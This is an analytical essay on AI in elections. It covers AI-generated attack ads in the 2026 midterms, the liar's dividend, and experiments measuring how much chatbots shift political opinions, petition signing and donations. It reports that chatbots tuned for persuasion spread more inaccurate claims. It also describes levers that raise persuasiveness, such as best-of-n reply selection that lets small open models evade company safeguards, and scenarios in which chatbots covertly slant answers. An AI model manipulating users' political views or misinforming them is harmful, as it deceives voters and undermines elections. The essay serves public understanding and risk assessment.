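American campaigns barely used AI in their ads in 2024. They spent about $50,000 promoting such ads, according to a Wesleyan Media Project estimate quoted in Shuham's *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (2026). Parties that spent billions could have afforded to make and show deepfakes, so they probably held back more out of caution or unfamiliarity with the tools than because of cost. An article for the Social Science Research Council warned that campaigns might not hold back in 2026.

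By early September 2026, researchers had identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, backed by almost $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). By October, the estimate had risen to $137 million (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the election, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times that of 2024, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

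The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was tiny. Total ad spending passed $7 billion before the end of October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so AI ads accounted for less than 3% of it. That share is probably an underestimate, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI, and the researchers relied on news reports, disclaimers and their own search for AI visuals. The AI total includes any ad they could tell had been made or improved with AI, not only deepfakes.

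Deck notes that Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads. In the September count, 69% of the ads had no AI disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing disclosures.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. The Express Tribune (2026) described an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which an AI version of Talarico recited social media posts he had written years earlier, then added "So true." Small type in a corner identified the video as AI-generated. The ad is hard to place in Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme because Talarico had written the posts but had never said them on camera or made that comment about them, and a viewer who missed the label would have thought he had.

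The group Citizens for Sanity ran other AI ads against Talarico. According to PolitiFact, they had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by June 22, a count that includes repeat views by the same person. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so the law did not cover ads shown months earlier. Talarico responded with his own ads. One carried the line "Made by humans, not AI," and in another he walked among television sets playing the attacks and denied them.

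Talarico won, but his victory does not show that the ads had no effect. He could have won even if they lowered his vote share by one percentage point, as long as a good year for Democrats raised it by four. Nor does his victory show that the ads backfired, because attackers tend to spend most against strong candidates, who may often win for reasons unrelated to the attacks. The race was also full of other messages. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports that ads in the race cost more than $112 million between September 8 and 27 alone, and that outside groups paid for 82.5% of that.

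AI content may have backfired in smaller races too, but nobody knows how those races would have gone without it. In an Ohio school board election in 2025, three men shared AI clips of their female opponents saying outrageous things, and the men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. In Alabama, a Republican candidate's ad featured an AI raccoon that claimed to be his opponent's pet. The ad failed to catch on, and many people called it creepy, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*.

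A better test would randomly assign areas to see either an AI-made attack ad or an ordinary one with the same message. The ordinary ad is needed to isolate what AI adds, since the campaign would have attacked its opponent anyway. Earlier field experiments with conventional ads suggest that both versions would have small effects.

The polling site FiftyPlusOne speculates in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* that AI videos mostly spread among influencers who already like the candidate. The videos may serve to bring in donations and followers without winning over many local voters.

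The spending fits the skeptics' argument about distribution. The $187 million paid for promotion, and a campaign has to buy an audience for an AI ad just as it does for any other. The September figures average nearly half a million dollars per ad. But the same figures make the experience of 2024 less reassuring, because once well-funded campaigns decided to use AI, they could pay for exposure that an anonymous propagandist would struggle to get.

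### The liar's dividend

In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Harris at a Detroit airport was made with AI, a well-known attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. The law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), considers this kind of denial a bigger danger than people being fooled by fakes. More AI ads could make such denials easier to believe, since voters who have seen a fake video of Talarico have a reason to doubt real ones.

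Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to the old tactic of dismissing true stories as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then saw a response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, the false denial increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. When they saw video evidence, the denial had little effect. The denials also did not lower people's general trust in the media.

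The result for written reports supports Simon and Altay, because a politician doesn't need deepfakes to call a news story false. Denials of videos probably failed because participants trusted what they saw on video, and the experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. If that trust has since declined, politicians may now be able to deny videos as successfully as they deny written reports.

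## Whether chatbots that converse with people escape the limits

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can ask a voter who disagrees what they object to, and respond. The skeptics were late to address this kind of persuasion, and in 2025 Simon and Altay treated it mainly as a question about close relationships between people and AI.

AI companions could sway an election only if many people bonded with them and the bond made the AI more persuasive, and Simon and Altay doubt both conditions. Intense attachments to chatbots seemed confined to small groups, and people who feel close to a chatbot still know that it is artificial. They argue that even long-term romantic partners seem to have limited influence on each other's politics. They also doubt that campaigns will get to use the chatbots people talk to every day. When they wrote, no AI company had said it would let parties send tailored messages through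 its chatbot, and they expected some countries to restrict such messages.

But strangers can persuade people too. In the main experiments on conversational persuasion, participants talked for a few minutes to a chatbot they had no relationship with.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

The largest of these experiments come from researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but they stayed for an average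 of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The average conversation moved participants 9.4 points up the agreement scale. This does not mean that 9.4% of them switched sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. A month after talking to another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

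Not every experiment has found this advantage. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes one in which interactive chats and personalized messages changed attitudes no more than a single generic message did.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also measured what makes a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
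|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different final training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
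| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The last row supports the skeptics, who have long doubted that personalization adds much. The third row is less favorable to them. The second model had learned from tens of thousands of earlier conversations which replies change minds. It raised a free model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get a persuasive chatbot without going through a large AI company and its safeguards.

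Changes that made the chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of their factual claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

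The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, true or false. Even so, a campaign that aimed only to persuade could spread a lot of misinformation unintentionally.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

Campaigns already have ads and canvassers, so what matters to them is whether chatbots persuade people better, and at first they did not. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with more than 10,000 people and found two of Anthropic's Claude models about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign ads.

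Newer models have persuaded people more than campaign ads did. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well four of them could build support for letting undocumented immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition. Conversations raised the share of people in favor by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and xAI's Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but a technical fault had left that ad blank, so the researchers had to estimate its effect from their earlier experiment. On both issues, the ad lasted a minute at most while the chatbot conversations had a median of seven turns, so some of the difference may come from the extra time.

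Chen, Kalla and Le also cast doubt on how much facts matter to persuasion. Telling Claude and Grok to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive, but in a second experiment the instruction cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0.

Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with AI shifted preferences between candidates, as well as support for a ballot measure. Their work covered three elections and 12 models. Candidate preferences would be expected to be harder to change than views on policies, since campaign ads hardly change whom Americans vote for in general elections. Chen, Kalla and Le point out that the study compared AI with ads only indirectly, using ad effects from earlier studies with different participants and settings.

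Live human persuaders are a tougher standard than a video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text chats about ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI models out-persuaded ordinary participants by 8.2 points on the 100-point scale, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

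Many of the debaters then returned for coaching. They practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. It normally wrote almost 300 words per message within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

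The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from volume than from any special insight into people. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

The contest suited the machine in some ways. It took place in writing, between strangers, whereas canvassers usually work face to face and much persuasion happens among people who know each other. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the humans could not use prepared answers.

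Most of the effect faded too. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, typically about ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions matters little to an election if they don't act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared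 with a chat about a neutral topic.

The conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. That fits the skeptics' view that AI will tend to reinforce existing political habits, but it is only partly reassuring, because a campaign can win by getting its own supporters to vote without converting anyone.

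Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested donations by giving participants a £1 bonus and inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are also much easier than voting, so the results may not carry over to turnout.

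### The cost of starting a conversation

The researchers paid their participants, who had agreed to spend several minutes reading and writing. Voters outside a study may not give a chatbot that much time. Ben Tappin, who helped run the British experiments, makes a version of the skeptics' argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025). He argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. If so, a propagandist would gain more by reaching more people than by making the message more persuasive.

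Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured what an audience for a chatbot costs. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads that invited people to talk to one, and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. In their first experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks. If conversations with people who clicked on an ad worked equally well, each changed mind would cost:

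> $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = about $74

Paying people $1 to talk lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a survey platform lowered it to $48. The researchers put the cost for ordinary video ads at $100, so the chatbot looks cheaper.

But the comparison assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the experiment and that the ad would keep only 1%. The 1% figure came from the most pessimistic of the 12 experts the researchers consulted. The median expert thought a real ad would keep 14% of its effect, or 0.7 percentage points. At 5 cents per view, changing one person's mind would then cost about $7, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's $74. Chen, Kalla and colleagues chose their assumptions to avoid underestimating the risk from chatbots, and more ordinary assumptions favor the skeptics.

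Scale is a further obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the ad to 130 million American adults would change an estimated 57,000 minds about one policy.

Campaigns may find cheaper ways to start a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and that some now reportedly use AI to reply to voters. Texts cost little to send, but the experiments do not show how many voters would answer one, let alone chat with an AI for 14 minutes, the median length of the British conversations about policy.

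Labeling chatbots as AI probably won't protect the people who do answer them. In one of Chen, Kalla and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. A notice that someone had instructed the chatbot to change the reader's mind might work better.

### When people start the conversation themselves

Hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, so the companies that run them do not have to buy attention. This is the best reason to think that chatbots could escape the limits that ads and posts face.

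So far, politics is a small part of that use. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, mostly to look up facts. Answering such questions is also different from trying to persuade people, which the chatbots in the experiments were instructed to do. Everyday use would become mass persuasion only if a company gave its chatbot a political goal or someone else gained control of it.

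The table illustrates how much exposure matters by multiplying the share of people who have a conversation by its lasting effect, for a country with 100 million adults. The 5-point effect comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues' first experiment, the 0.9% from their ad, and the 8% from Pew. The other numbers are invented, and the results are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Adults who have a conversation | Lasting effect (percentage points) | Minds changed |
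|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign shows every adult an ad for its chatbot | 0.9% | 5 | 45,000 |
| People ask chatbots about the election, and every chatbot argues for the same side | 8% | 5 | 400,000 |
| People ask chatbots about the election, and every chatbot slants its answers slightly | 8% | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Half of all adults ask, and every chatbot argues for the same side | 50% | 5 | 2,500,000 |

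In the second scenario, 0.4% of adults change their minds, which could decide a close election. But every major chatbot would have to favor the same side, and people who only wanted to know where to vote would have to stay and hear a political argument. Rival companies, journalists and researchers would also have many chances to notice the bias. A slight slant would be harder to detect, but it would change fewer minds unless people encountered it repeatedly. Researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. This matters a great deal because the effect of a single conversation mostly disappears within a year.

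The need to find an audience therefore still limits campaigns and foreign propagandists. It is much less of a limit for the owner of a popular chatbot, or for a government that can tell the owner what to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the similar concern that even if every campaign could use the same AI, its supplier could decide which positions it will argue for.

### What AI companies test for

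AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on such risks, originally included persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it and left the problem to other measures, such as its rules against political campaigning with its products and its investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

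The skeptics' argument gives OpenAI's decision some support, since a persuasive model is not a catastrophe if it has no audience. OpenAI's earlier tests were also a poor guide to the danger. The company had rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion, but Chen, Kalla and colleagues object that it based the rating mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were.

A better test would measure attitudes before and after a conversation, as the experiments did. It still would not measure exposure, which depends on what happens after release. To track exposure, a company would need to monitor how often its chatbot takes a side when people ask about politics, and outsiders would need some way to check whether the company had instructed it to. Neither step would cover a small open model that a propagandist has tuned at home. The best defenses against such a model are probably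 those that make an audience hard to reach, such as limits on fake accounts and mass texting.
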